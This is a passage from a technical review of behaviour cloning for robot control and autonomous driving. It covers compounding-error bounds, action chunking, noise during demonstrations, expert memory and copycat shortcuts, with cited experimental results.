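Here *c* is a constant, and *L* and *M* limit the slope and curvature of the policy's action. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. More data delays the growth but doesn't prevent it. If doubling the number of recordings halves *ε_n*, each doubling extends the usable horizon by only about 14 steps.

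The proof builds two systems that produce identical recordings but need opposite corrections. With one choice of numbers, the state has two parts, *p* and *q*, and the policy chooses two actions, *u* and *v*:

$$\text{System A:}\quad p_{\text{next}}=1.4p+0.6q+u,\qquad q_{\text{next}}=-0.6p+0.2q+v$$
$$\text{System B:}\quad p_{\text{next}}=-0.9p+0.6q+u,\qquad q_{\text{next}}=0.2q+v$$

With no action, *p* and *q* decay to zero in both systems. In system A, *p* would grow on its own, but it pushes *q* in the opposite direction, and *q* then pulls *p* back.

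The expert for system A chooses *u* = −1.4*p* − 0.6*q*, and the expert for system B chooses *u* = 0.9*p* − 0.6*q*. Each brings *p* to zero in one step. In this region *p* is always 0 in the recordings, so both experts appear to follow the same rule, *u* = −0.6*q* and *v* = 0. A learner that copies this rule cancels the effect of *q* on *p*, which kept *p* under control in system A.

The learner must still respond when *p* is not zero. If it adds *a* times *p* to *u*, each step multiplies *p* by 1.4 + *a* in system A and by −0.9 + *a* in system B. For *p* to shrink, *a* must be below −0.4 in A but above −0.1 in B, so no value works for both. Even the best compromise, −0.25, makes *p* grow by 15% per step in either system. A tiny error is enough to start this growth. Some runs begin in another region, where the expert follows a complicated curve that the learner can only approximate, and the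 approximation error leaves *p* slightly off zero.

A different loss function can't help, because the recordings contain nothing that distinguishes the two systems. The bound therefore also applies to offline reinforcement learning, even with a known reward, and to inverse reinforcement learning that never runs the system. A learner that knew the system's dynamics could avoid the problem by considering only policies that keep it stable. Doing nothing would also keep both systems stable, but it would imitate the expert poorly. In simulations of a similar system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that random actions eventually did better than every learned policy. During one training run, the policy's error when it ran the system rose while its error on held-out recordings fell.

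### Policies that escape, and systems that no policy escapes

Dropping any one of the restrictions on simple policies defeats this construction. Suppose that each step multiplies a deviation *p* by either 1.1 or −1.1, and the learner doesn't know which. Several kinds of policy can bring it under control:

- A policy that depends on time can add −1.1*p* on odd steps and 1.1*p* on even steps. One of the two cancels the deviation exactly.
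- A policy with memory can compare its last action with the result, work out the sign and cancel the deviation from then on.
- A policy with state-dependent randomness can choose between −1.1*p* and 1.1*p* by tossing a coin. After ten steps the chance that it has never chosen correctly is about one in a thousand, though in that case the deviation has grown more than 2,600-fold.
- A policy that changes abruptly can use one correction or the other depending on the size of *p*, alternating between ever narrower bands near zero.

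Researchers usually justify elaborate policies by the need to represent several *modes*, or distinct ways of doing the same task. These examples suggest that such policies can help even when the expert has only one mode. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, can be more random in some states than in others. An action chunk adds a form of memory, because its later actions depend on an old observation. In the simulations of Simchowitz and colleagues, a diffusion policy had less compounding error than ordinary regression, and executing four or eight actions at a time reduced it further. They proved that the alternative strategies work on the systems constructed to prove their bound, but this does not guarantee that they work on every stable system.

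If the system may be unstable without feedback, no policy is guaranteed to avoid exponential error growth, even when the expert keeps the system stable. For every method that learns only from recordings, there is a task on which the extra cost is at least a constant times the smaller of 2ᵀ*ε_n* and 1. At that rate, an error of one in a million reaches 1 after 20 steps. The result covers policies with memory, abrupt changes and any kind of randomness. It requires the number of dimensions in the state to grow with the logarithm of the horizon, which suggests why the earlier tricks fail. A policy can try both signs when there is only one dimension, but many dimensions allow too many possible responses to try before the deviation becomes large.

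The bounds depend on the recordings staying in a narrow region, as they do when *p* is always zero. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain behaviour cloning has only limited compounding error if the expert keeps the system stable and the recorded states are spread out widely enough.

### Action chunks in stable systems

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that action chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially when the system is stable without feedback. A policy cannot react to a deviation while it carries out a chunk, so it cannot amplify the deviation, and the system has time to damp it.

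This works only if the chunk is long enough. In system A, a deviation in *p* grows to about 1.7 times its original size over three steps if the policy doesn't react to it, and doesn't fall below its original size until the tenth step. A policy that takes a new observation after three steps would therefore react to a deviation larger than the original one. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the system's temporary amplification and of the policy's sensitivity to the state. If deviations eventually shrink by 10% per step, doubling the amplification adds about seven steps to the required length.

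The guarantee has the form

$$E_{\text{use}} \le K\,E_{\text{rec}}$$

where *E*_rec is the expected squared error of the policy's actions on the expert's recordings, summed over the run. *E*_use is the expected squared distance between the policy's run and the expert's run from the same start, also summed but with at most 1 counted per step. The constant *K* depends on the stability and smoothness of the system and policy but not on the horizon. The proof also requires the chunk to be a sequence of actions that a stable policy would produce in some stable simulated system, which need not resemble the real one. Ordinary training doesn't enforce this.

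Zhang and colleagues tested the prediction on a six-dimensional system of the kind used in the lower bound. They trained policies with chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 actions on 100 recorded runs of 64 steps, and all had training errors of at most one millionth. When the policies were run, errors grew exponentially for the one that replanned at every step, and longer chunks reduced them.

They then used tool_hang, a simulated robot task that needs precise insertion. The expert was a deterministic policy that saw the full state, so neither hidden information nor multiple modes could explain why chunks helped. Across 150 test runs per setting, executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, but long chunks lowered it again. Predicting more actions without executing them made less difference. At 20 actions a second, executing 32 actions leaves the robot without a new observation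 for 1.6 seconds.

On HalfCheetah, a simulated running figure, chunks made performance much worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to low-level control. In tool_hang, the policy outputs target positions, and a fast controller moves the arm towards them and corrects small disturbances. The running figure has no such controller, so the system is unstable without feedback.

Measurements give only weak support to the idea that position-controlled arms damp errors. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, disturbed single actions in twelve simulated manipulation tasks and tracked the resulting deviation for 24 steps. The deviation clearly shrank in at most 6% of states on any task, and in most states it neither doubled nor halved. Damping may also not be the only reason chunks help, since *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance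 in Robotic Control?* (2026) finds the same reduction in compounding error when a policy chooses every action from an old observation.

### Noise during demonstrations

For systems that are unstable without feedback, the recordings themselves have to change. One way is to disturb the expert's actions during the demonstration, so that the expert has to show how to recover. In the example with systems A and B, the expert's response to a single push that moves *p* away from zero would reveal which system it is.

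*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) chooses the noise to resemble the learner's own errors. The method trains a policy on the demonstrations collected so far and compares the policy's actions with the expert's on held-out demonstrations. It then adds random disturbances during the next demonstrations, making them larger in the directions where the policy errs more. It can also scale up the noise to allow for larger errors when the policy is used. The learner never has to control the robot during data collection.

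In four simulated movement tasks, DART matched the performance of DAgger. On Humanoid, a simulated walking figure with 17 controls, DART took a third of the computing time DAgger did. The disturbances lowered the expert's reward during data collection by only 5%, while the policies that DAgger ran earned over 80% less than the expert.

Laskey and colleagues also had four people train a real robot to clear a path to a bottle by pushing objects aside. With 40 demonstrations per method, the robot succeeded in 79% of trials with DART and 49% with behaviour cloning. Doubling the noise reduced DART's success rate to 72%, perhaps because people found it hard to demonstrate the task with that much noise.

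Zhang and colleagues prove that the noise doesn't have to match the learner's errors. The expert must keep the system stable, and the expert, system and learned policy must all be smooth. Half the demonstrations include random noise of size *σ*, equally likely in every direction, and the other half are undisturbed. A policy trained on both then satisfies

$$E_{\text{use}} \le K\,\frac{T}{\sigma^{2}}\,E_{\text{rec}}$$

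where *E*_rec now covers both kinds of demonstration. The exponential factor has become a linear one. The noise works because it enters the system through the actions, just as the policy's errors do. Directions in which errors grow quickly are therefore also the ones in which the noise spreads the recordings most widely. Larger noise improves the guarantee up to a limit set by the smoothness of the system and policy.

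The robot executes the disturbed action, but the training target is the action that the expert intended. On HalfCheetah, using the disturbed action as the target ruined the policy. The procedure leaves half of the runs undisturbed because, with many controls, random pushes rarely leave the system close to the expert's normal path. A policy trained only on disturbed runs can fit them perfectly and still have a squared error of order *σ*⁴ on that path.

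With this procedure, behaviour cloning on HalfCheetah performed about as well as DAgger and DART, which each collected data in five rounds. The largest noise tested moved each control by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. On Humanoid, simple noise was more reliable than either DAgger or DART.

The Humanoid result seems to contradict Laskey and colleagues' finding that noise equally strong in every direction worked badly, but the amount of noise may explain the difference better than its direction. Laskey and colleagues' comparison used a variance of 1 for each of the 17 controls, a typical total size of about 4, while Zhang and colleagues used at most 0.25 and left half the demonstrations undisturbed. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, 2026) avoids a search over noise levels by estimating the right amount from the spread of the policy's own predicted actions, and it matched the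 best level found in hindsight.

This theorem shows that a learner can avoid exponential error growth without training on its own rollouts, since the disturbed demonstrations come from the expert. It requires an expert who can correct the disturbances as they happen, which may be impractical for a car in traffic or for delicate work with a robot hand. Zhang and colleagues leave open how much repeated interaction with the expert would add.

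### Why the discrete results are more favourable

For discrete actions, the argument of Foster and colleagues bounds the share of runs in which the policy ever departs from the expert. This argument holds however the system reacts to a departure, because a run can lose at most its total reward. When actions are continuous and the expert is deterministic, almost every run contains a departure, so the same argument shows only that the policy might lose all of its reward.

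The experts in the lower bound for stable systems are simple policies that the learner could represent, so misspecification doesn't explain the difference. Recovery is also easy for the expert in systems A and B, which removes any deviation in *p* in a single step. DAgger's guarantee relies on this kind of recoverability. A policy trained only on recordings has to act without the expert's help, and its reaction to a deviation makes the deviation grow.

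Many robot models turn continuous actions into discrete ones by dividing each action's range into bins and predicting the bin as a token. The model can then match the expert's token exactly, but the robot executes a rounded action, and the rounding error can grow like any other deviation. Cao and Xie (2026) prove in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that the effect of rounding grows only polynomially with the horizon if the system is stable under the expert and the probabilities of the rounded actions change gradually with the state. Limiting how quickly a deterministic policy's action can change does not rule out exponential growth.

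The lower bounds and the two remedies also assume that the expert acts only on the current state and that the learner sees all of it. But a person guiding a robot arm may be responding to something that happened several seconds earlier. A policy that sees only the latest camera image can then fail even if the system damps every error.

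## Robot experiments: compounding error or missing memory

Robot policies trained by behaviour cloning often do better when they carry out a chunk of ten or so actions before observing again, even though observing before every action should let them correct mistakes as soon as they happen. The usual explanation is compounding error, because a policy that observes less often has fewer chances to react badly to its own mistakes. Two papers from August 2026 tested this explanation and found it incomplete. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, by Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, compared policies that use action chunks with policies that act on old observations. Zeng and colleagues varied whether the demonstrating expert used memory.

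Replanning from new observations does not reliably correct errors. Goyal disturbed a single action and then let the trained policy replan at every step, but this rarely turned a growing deviation into one that clearly shrank.

### Experts who use memory

An expert is *non-Markovian* if its actions depend on something missing from the policy's current observation, such as what the expert did a moment ago or intends to do next. A *Markovian*, or memoryless, expert acts on the current observation alone. People who demonstrate tasks are almost always non-Markovian.

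In one of the simulated tasks that Lazzati and colleagues studied, a person guides a robot arm down to a drawer handle, pauses, perhaps to check the grip, and then pulls. The images during the pause are nearly identical. If the pause lasts ten steps, the person waits after the first nine images and pulls after the tenth. A policy that receives only the current image can at best learn to pull with 10% probability at each step. One run in ten would then pull at once, and about one in 24 would still be waiting after 30 steps, while a policy that always took the most likely action would never pull.

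More recordings would not solve this problem. Lazzati and colleagues give the example of an expert that starts at a random point on a line of 1,000 positions, picks a direction at random and keeps going until it reaches an end, which always happens within 1,000 steps. A memoryless policy can only learn how often the expert moved right from each position. Near the middle that is about half the time, so the policy often reverses direction there. Even with unlimited recordings, about 14% of its runs fail to reach an end within 1,000 steps.

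Both failures can begin without covariate shift because the policy is misspecified, in that it lacks necessary information even in situations that the expert visited.

### Acting on old observations

Lazzati and colleagues trained diffusion policies on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. The policies received camera images and predicted the next 20 actions, which cover one second of movement. The same network can carry out one or ten of these actions before replanning. It can also run as a *delayed policy*, which replans at every step but uses an observation from several steps earlier. With a delay of five, the action at step 100 comes from the image at step 95.

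Delayed policies are a useful test because they lack two supposed advantages of chunks. They choose a new action at every step, so they don't shorten the effective horizon, and they don't commit to a sequence of actions that belong together (*temporal consistency*). Yet the delayed policy succeeded in 94.0% of runs on Libero-90, compared with 89.2% for chunks of ten and 68.9% for replanning from the current image. On four smaller sets of Libero tasks, delayed policies came within two percentage points of chunks.

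Another common explanation is that predicting many actions teaches the network better internal features. A network trained on chunks beat one trained on single actions when both executed one action at a time. But a network trained directly on single delayed actions performed about as well as a delayed policy extracted from a network trained on chunks.

Old observations help partly because they make up for missing memory. On held-out demonstrations, the network predicted the person's action most accurately from the image ten steps earlier. If people acted only on what the current image shows, an older image could not be more informative. At the drawer, if the delay is longer than the pause, the policy can time the pull from an image of the hand still approaching the handle.

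Old observations can also reduce compounding error, because the robot had accumulated less error when it made them. Lazzati and colleagues illustrate this with a point that should move straight up. At each step, the policy moves the point sideways by a small error *ε* plus the distance it observes between the point and the correct path. The distance is *ε* after one step, 3*ε* after two and 7*ε* after three. After 20 steps, it is more than a million times *ε*. It would be 120*ε* if the policy executed actions in chunks of ten, because it would react to its own error only once, and 65*ε* if the policy always used an observation ten steps old.

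The general theorem covers deterministic systems in which a difference in state or action never produces a larger difference in the next state. It also assumes that the reward and the policy vary smoothly with the state. A policy that acts on the current state can lose reward in proportion to 2ᵀ*ε*, where *T* is the horizon. With chunks of *k* actions or a delay of *k* steps, the loss is at most of order

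$$(k+1)^{T/k}\,\varepsilon$$

For *k* = 10, this means growth of about 27% per step instead of 100%. The result holds only if the policy also predicts the later actions to within *ε*, which the measurements on Libero-90 make plausible. Errors still grow exponentially for a fixed *k*, whereas Zhang and colleagues removed that growth by assuming that the system damps deviations. The weaker assumption here fits better with Goyal's finding that damping is rare.

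The experiments can't fully separate memory from compounding error, because an old observation helps with both. On several Libero tasks, the current image predicted the person's actions about as well as any older one, yet chunks still raised the success rate considerably. Across the 90 tasks, the predictive advantage of older images correlated little with the gain from chunks. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that memory explains only part of the gain. However, they averaged prediction error over whole demonstrations. At the drawer, the memoryless and delayed policies differed only around the pause, which decides whether the run succeeds but would hardly affect the average.

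### When a fixed delay is not enough

Delayed policies did less well on four tasks from Robomimic, another simulated benchmark. Here the policies received exact object positions instead of images and learned from 200 demonstrations by one experienced operator. The table gives success rates in percent. The Robomimic results for chunks and fixed delays are the best of the settings tried.

| Task | Replanning at every step | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay | Chunks from five networks |
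|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 94.1 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 | 90.6 |
| Robomimic can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 | 98.5 |
| Robomimic square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 | 88.3 |
| Robomimic transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 41.5 |
| Robomimic tool_hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 | 87.6 |

Lazzati and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to *implicit ensembling*. An ensemble is a group of models whose combined predictions reduce the effect of individual errors. A network trained on chunks learns to predict each recorded action separately from the current observation, the one before it, and so on. Executing a chunk uses these predictors in turn, while a fixed delay uses only one of them. To test this, they ran policies that chose a delay between zero and nine steps at random for every action. These policies nearly matched or beat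 chunk execution on every task.

In another test, the policy went through the delays in the same order as a chunk but drew each action separately, so neighbouring actions no longer had to fit together. The success rate on tool_hang was 75.2% both with chunks and with separately drawn actions, which is good evidence against temporal consistency as the explanation, at least at 20 actions a second. At 50 to 60 actions a second, delayed policies no longer matched chunks, perhaps because people don't update their movements that often, so neighbouring recorded actions belong to the same decision.

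The evidence for ensembling is less clear. Ensembles usually average their predictions, and averaging over delays reduced the prediction error on held-out Robomimic demonstrations. But on tool_hang, averaging over delays succeeded in only 42.2% of runs, far fewer than random delays did. With five separately trained networks and chunks of ten, choosing a network at random succeeded more often than averaging on tool_hang (87% against 75%) but less often on transport (23% against 42%). Better prediction alone doesn't explain this pattern. Randomness itself may help, as it does in some of the systems that Simchowitz and colleagues constructed.

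Tests on a real Franka robot arm gave a similar ranking. The robot had to put a carrot in a bowl, take bread out of a toaster and put sushi in a cup, with 50 demonstrations per task and 50 test runs per method. Replanning at every step did poorly, a fixed delay helped, and random delays matched or beat action chunking.

Lazzati and colleagues also ran π0.5, a large pretrained robot model that others had adapted to Libero. When it replanned at every step, it succeeded in 84% of runs on Libero-10, compared with 20% for their own policy. They suspect this is partly because the developers had removed pauses from the demonstrations. That would fit the memory explanation, but the models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be conclusive.

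### Changing only the expert

Zeng and colleagues tested the role of memory more directly. For a simulated task in which a robot screws a leg into a table top, they wrote a script that acts only on the current and previous states. The learner also received two frames, so it had all the information the script used. They then added hidden variations to the script to mimic human behaviour. It followed waypoints shifted by amounts fixed at the start of the run, waited up to 16 steps before moving to the next stage, and repeated alignment movements a hidden number of times. They recorded demonstrations from both versions of the script and from a human operator.

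All policies predicted 15 actions and executed between 1 and 15 of them before replanning. For policies trained on recordings from the human or the script with hidden habits, success rose and then fell as the replanning interval grew. For policies trained on the memoryless script, replanning after every action worked best, and success declined almost steadily as the interval grew. Comparisons between human and memoryless experts on three other tasks gave the same result.

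| Task | Recordings per expert | Best interval, human expert | Best interval, memoryless expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table leg | 200 | 6 actions | 1 action |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 300 | 4 or 5 actions | 1 action |
| Inserting a gear | 200 | Intermediate | 1 action |
| Kitchen tasks | 581 | Intermediate | 1 action |

The failures also look like missing memory. Policies that replanned often would hover over the table leg and keep aligning the gripper without ever grasping. In the kitchen, the robot would approach the light switch, change course towards a knob and collide with it. Replanning less often helps the robot get through such ambiguous moments. A policy that replans every ten steps has only about a one in ten chance of replanning at any particular ambiguous step, and it can't get trapped in a loop shorter than ten steps.

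The two scripts for the table leg provide the cleanest comparison, because in the other tasks the human and memoryless experts differed in more than memory. The memoryless gear expert had small random disturbances added to its actions, which spread the recordings more widely and may also have reduced compounding error. In the kitchen, the learner received the planned order of the subtasks only when it learned from the memoryless expert.

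### The conflict over tool_hang

These results seem to contradict those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that chunks helped on tool_hang even though the expert was memoryless and the learner saw the full state. Zeng and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the difference. Zhang and colleagues used only 50 or 100 demonstrations, which may have made compounding error unusually severe. Their expert also succeeded only about 70% of the time, and keeping only its successful runs may have made the recordings look as if they came from an expert with memory.

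Experiments support the explanation based on the amount of data. When Zeng and colleagues trained on 100 recordings of the memoryless table-leg script, executing four actions at a time worked best, but with 200 or more recordings, executing one at a time did. With human demonstrations on Libero-90, chunks kept an advantage over replanning at every step, but it fell from 39 percentage points with 10 demonstrations per task to 20 points with 50.

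The explanation based on failed runs is weaker. A deterministic, memoryless expert always takes the same action in the same state, whether or not its failed runs are discarded. Discarding them does leave fewer kinds of situation in the recordings, which again points to limited data. Most plausibly, chunks compensate for compounding error when data is scarce and for missing memory when the expert is human. Nobody has yet tested this on tool_hang itself with more recordings of the same expert.

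### What corrections can repair

If compounding error were the main reason for long replanning intervals, training on the policy's own rollouts should make long intervals unnecessary. Zeng and colleagues tested this with a variant of HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), which Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) designed for human experts. When people control a vehicle under ordinary DAgger, they may steer badly because it responds to them only some of the time or not at all. In HG-DAgger, a person watches the policy act, takes over when the situation becomes unsafe and keeps control until it is safe again. Only the person's actions during these recoveries go into the training data.

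Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a driving task, weaving between stationary cars. All policies started with behaviour cloning on 10,000 labelled steps, then went through five rounds of training that each added up to 2,000 more. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or further behaviour cloning, measured by collisions and departures from the road. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the policy had more control. The test used only eight obstacle layouts, so the general ranking is better supported than the exact size of any difference.

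For the table leg, Zeng and colleagues started from policies trained on 200 recordings and ran three rounds of corrections, separately for five replanning intervals. In each round, one person marked where failed runs had first gone wrong. The scripted expert then took over from those points, and 40 of its corrections were added to the training data. With the memoryless expert, the corrections slightly improved results at shorter intervals. With the expert that had hidden habits, the advantage of longer intervals didn't noticeably change. The corrections mostly fixed missed insertions and poor screwing, but the endless alignment movements remained.

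Part of what looks like compounding error is therefore missing information, and training on rollouts may not fix it. At the drawer handle, the expert's answer still depends on how long the robot has been waiting. With more answers, the policy can better estimate how often the expert pulls, but it still can't tell when to pull. Kelly and colleagues allow for this difference in their notation, where the human acts on the full state and the policy acts only on an observation of it.

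Training with a reward might avoid the problem, because a reward for opening the drawer would not depend on imitating the pause. Zeng and colleagues' memoryless experts succeeded more than 90% of the time, so these tasks don't require human-like memory. Neither group tested whether training on rollouts with a reward would remove the need for long intervals.

### Giving the policy more history

A direct remedy for missing memory is to give the policy a longer *context*, meaning more of its recent observations. Zeng and colleagues increased the context from 2 frames to up to 20. On the table-leg task, with 200 human demonstrations, the policy did best replanning every six actions when it had 2 frames of context, and every one or two actions when it had 16 or 20 frames. With a long enough context, replanning after every action became the best or nearly the best choice in the block, gear and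 kitchen tasks.

They also trained a two-armed robot to tip exactly one pill out of a bottle and to slide a paper slip into a tight plastic bag. The table shows success rates over 20 runs, with the robot taking ten actions a second.

| Task | Context | Replanning every 2 actions | Every 4 actions | Every 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pill | 2 frames | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Pill | 8 frames | 90% | 80% | 60% |
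| Pill | 12 frames | 75% | 70% | 60% |
| Paper slip | 2 frames | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Paper slip | 8 frames | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| Paper slip | 12 frames | 75% | 65% | 65% |

Frequent replanning did worse than long intervals with a short context, but better with 8 frames, on both tasks. The evidence that the best long-context policy beats the best short-context one is weaker, since the difference is only three runs out of 20 for the pill and one for the paper slip. The difference is also small in simulation. With 1,000 recordings of the script with hidden habits, the best long-context policy succeeded in 93.2% of runs and the best 2-frame policy in 90.6%, a difference of 13 runs in 500 that could be due to chance.

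Policies with longer context also need more data. With only 200 recordings of that script, long-context policies still did worse when they replanned after fewer than four actions. In one version of the block-pushing task, success fell substantially as the context grew. Lazzati and colleagues report that policies with a full history usually perform very poorly, which they attribute to the much larger range of inputs these policies have to learn from. A longer history also shows what the expert has just been doing, and a policy may learn to continue that instead of responding to the scene.

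## Experiments on shortcuts learned from recorded history

Extra history can make a driving policy worse. Suppose a driver either brakes or accelerates at each step, and switches between the two at 50 of 1,000 recorded steps. A model that repeats the previous action is right at the other 950 steps, or 95% of the time, but wrong at every switch. When the model drives, the previous action is its own. If the car starts at a red light, the model brakes at the first step and keeps braking even after the light turns green.

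A second model might look only at the light and misread it 8% of the time. It would score 92% on the recordings but pull away almost as soon as the light turned green. Training for accuracy on the recordings therefore favours the model that never moves.

A policy can learn to copy past actions even if they are not among its inputs. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) reports that policies commonly recover them from earlier images, since two successive frames show whether the car has moved. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) describes the typical symptom as low error on both training and held-out recordings but poor performance in use. Its example is a car that brakes late or not at all when a pedestrian appears.

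### Causal confusion

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the problem with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. The first network can fit the recordings by braking whenever the light is on. But braking is what turns the light on, so when the network drives on the road, nothing prompts it to start braking. *Causal confusion* means mistaking something that accompanies the expert's action for its cause.

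The experiments used five tasks simpler than the brake-light example: driving a car out of a valley (MountainCar), making a figure hop (Hopper) and playing three Atari games. In one version of each task, the input included the previous action, either as an extra number or as a digit on the game screen. In the other, random noise replaced the number, or the screen had no digit. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same. Policies given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as policies without it, or never did. In Pong, they predicted held-out actions better but earned less reward.

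De Haan and colleagues also cite Wang and colleagues, who trained policies to drive in the video game GTA V with and without the car's past path as an input.

| Measure | With past path | Without past path |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The policy that predicted less accurately drove better on all three measures, although the collision counts varied widely. Wang and colleagues had disturbed the expert during the demonstrations, so the recordings included recoveries, but these did not prevent the problem.

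Statistics on the recordings alone could not identify the misleading input. In MountainCar, the previous action carried 0.65 bits of information about the next action, while the two true causes, the car's position and speed, carried 0.38 and 0.71. A standard test measures how much information each input adds once the previous state and action are known. In MountainCar, the previous state and action fully determine the current position and speed, so the test wrongly suggested that neither was a cause.

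De Haan and colleagues therefore trained one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden. Each subset represents a hypothesis about what the expert responds to, and there are two ways to choose between them:

- **Trial runs:** The policy runs with different subsets, and the method estimates from the total rewards which inputs help.
- **Expert queries:** The expert labels the situations in which the subsets lead to the most disagreement.

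In MountainCar and Hopper, tens of trial runs were enough to identify the right inputs. Expert queries also helped, and needed far fewer answers than DAgger, which took hundreds in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to reach similar rewards. For the Atari games, the method first compressed each image to 30 or 50 numbers. Trial runs removed the damage caused by the digit in two of the three games, but expert queries did not work.

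Closed-loop training avoided the shortcut in Hopper without searching for causes. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy on its own rollouts, using rewards from a discriminator. GAIL learned about equally well whether or not its input included the previous action, although it needed about 1,500 runs. It did not learn on the Atari games, so this evidence comes from one simple task.

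### Cars that never pull away

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found a similar failure in the CARLA driving simulator and named it the *inertia problem*. Their policy received one camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command. Speed alone makes the shortcut possible, because a stationary car in the recordings almost always stays stationary at the next step.

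Codevilla and colleagues' benchmark, NoCrash, has 25 routes at each of three traffic densities. A run succeeds only if the car reaches its goal in time without a significant collision. They counted an inertia failure when the car stood still, without using the throttle, for at least the last 8 seconds before time ran out. They trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving by a scripted expert. The share of inertia failures rose with the amount of data, and 10 hours gave the best results in most conditions. They suggest that the additional recordings mostly repeated common behaviour.

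In an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather and empty streets, the policy trained on 10 hours succeeded in 91% of runs and ran out of time in 4%. With 100 hours, it succeeded in 55% and ran out of time in 42%. But these timeouts may not all be inertia failures, and in the same town with familiar weather, timeouts fell from 13% to 8% with more data. Two networks that differed only in their random seed also failed in different ways, as one had more collisions with other vehicles and the other stopped too often.

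As a partial remedy, Codevilla and colleagues also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image. This encourages it to use visual cues to speed, such as free space or a traffic light. In the unfamiliar town and weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but hardly changed in regular traffic. Some cars still failed to restart after stopping. The recordings already included steering disturbances, from which the network could learn how to return to the lane but not when to pull away.

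### Measuring how much a policy copies

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, measured copying of past actions in six simulated movement tasks. They removed speeds from the observations, so a policy needed at least two frames to tell how fast its body was moving. For each task, they trained a small network to predict the next action from the previous nine, once on the expert's runs and once on the learned policy's. The prediction error was roughly 3 to 40 times lower for the learned policies than for the expert. Across tasks, policies with more predictable actions tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward, and some simulated cheetahs never started to run.

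This measure can overstate copying. A network trained to predict an average action averages out any randomness in the expert's behaviour, which would make its own actions more predictable even without a shortcut. Adding a second frame raised the reward in five of the six tasks, so a policy can benefit from history while copying too much from it.

### Passing a driving test without looking at the road

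Copying can also distort a benchmark. Researchers often test planners in open loop on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, by comparing the planned path with the one the driver took. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) tested a planner that used no camera or laser data. The planner predicted the car's next six positions from its speed, its acceleration and its path over the past four frames, and it scored well. The paper attributes this to the metrics, since a car's recent motion indicates much of its future path.

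For example, suppose 95 of 100 clips show steady driving and 5 show hard braking. A planner that continues the current motion might be off by 0.3 metres in the steady clips and 10 metres in the braking clips, an average of about 0.8 metres. A planner that always brakes in time but is off by 1 metre in every clip would score worse.

A planner can pass without seeing the road, but this doesn't prove that planners with cameras ignore them. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) provide more direct evidence in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* They found that planners given the car's own speed and similar data relied mainly on those and underused the camera images, which they attribute to the relatively simple driving in nuScenes. They propose an additional metric that checks whether the planned path stays on the road. This catches some bad plans, but it misses a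 stopped car that never restarts, because that car stays on the road.

### Three regimes of covariate shift

Spencer and colleagues dispute the diagnosis of causal confusion, because the learner in de Haan and colleagues' tasks could observe everything that mattered. They repeated experiments in which others had reported weak results from behaviour cloning, and got reasonable results with stronger optimization and different models. In their view, the difficulty depends on whether the model can represent the expert and on which situations the recordings cover.

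| Regime | Can the model represent the expert? | Does the expert visit the situations the policy reaches? | What the policy needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Enough recordings |
| "Goldilocks" | No | Yes, at least occasionally | Recordings and a simulator |
| Hard | No | Not all of them | New answers from the expert |

The easy regime assumes that training can bring the error to zero. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that, with continuous actions, the remaining error can still grow exponentially.

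In the Goldilocks regime, let *C* be the largest factor by which the policy visits any situation more often than the expert does. The bound for behaviour cloning is then

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + \min(C\mu\varepsilon T,\ \varepsilon T^2)$$

where *ε* is again the error rate on recordings and *μ* the largest extra cost of one mistake. With an error rate of 1%, 100 steps, a *μ* of 1 and a *C* of 5, the extra cost is at most 5 instead of 100.

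Spencer and colleagues propose a method called ALICE to remove the factor *C* without new answers from the expert. One version runs the policy in a simulator and weights each recorded example by an estimate of how many times more often its situation occurs in the rollouts than in the recordings. For example, a car stationary at a green light might account for 1% of recorded steps but 50% of a copying policy's rollout. Each such example would get a weight of 50, so repeating the last action would no longer fit the data well.

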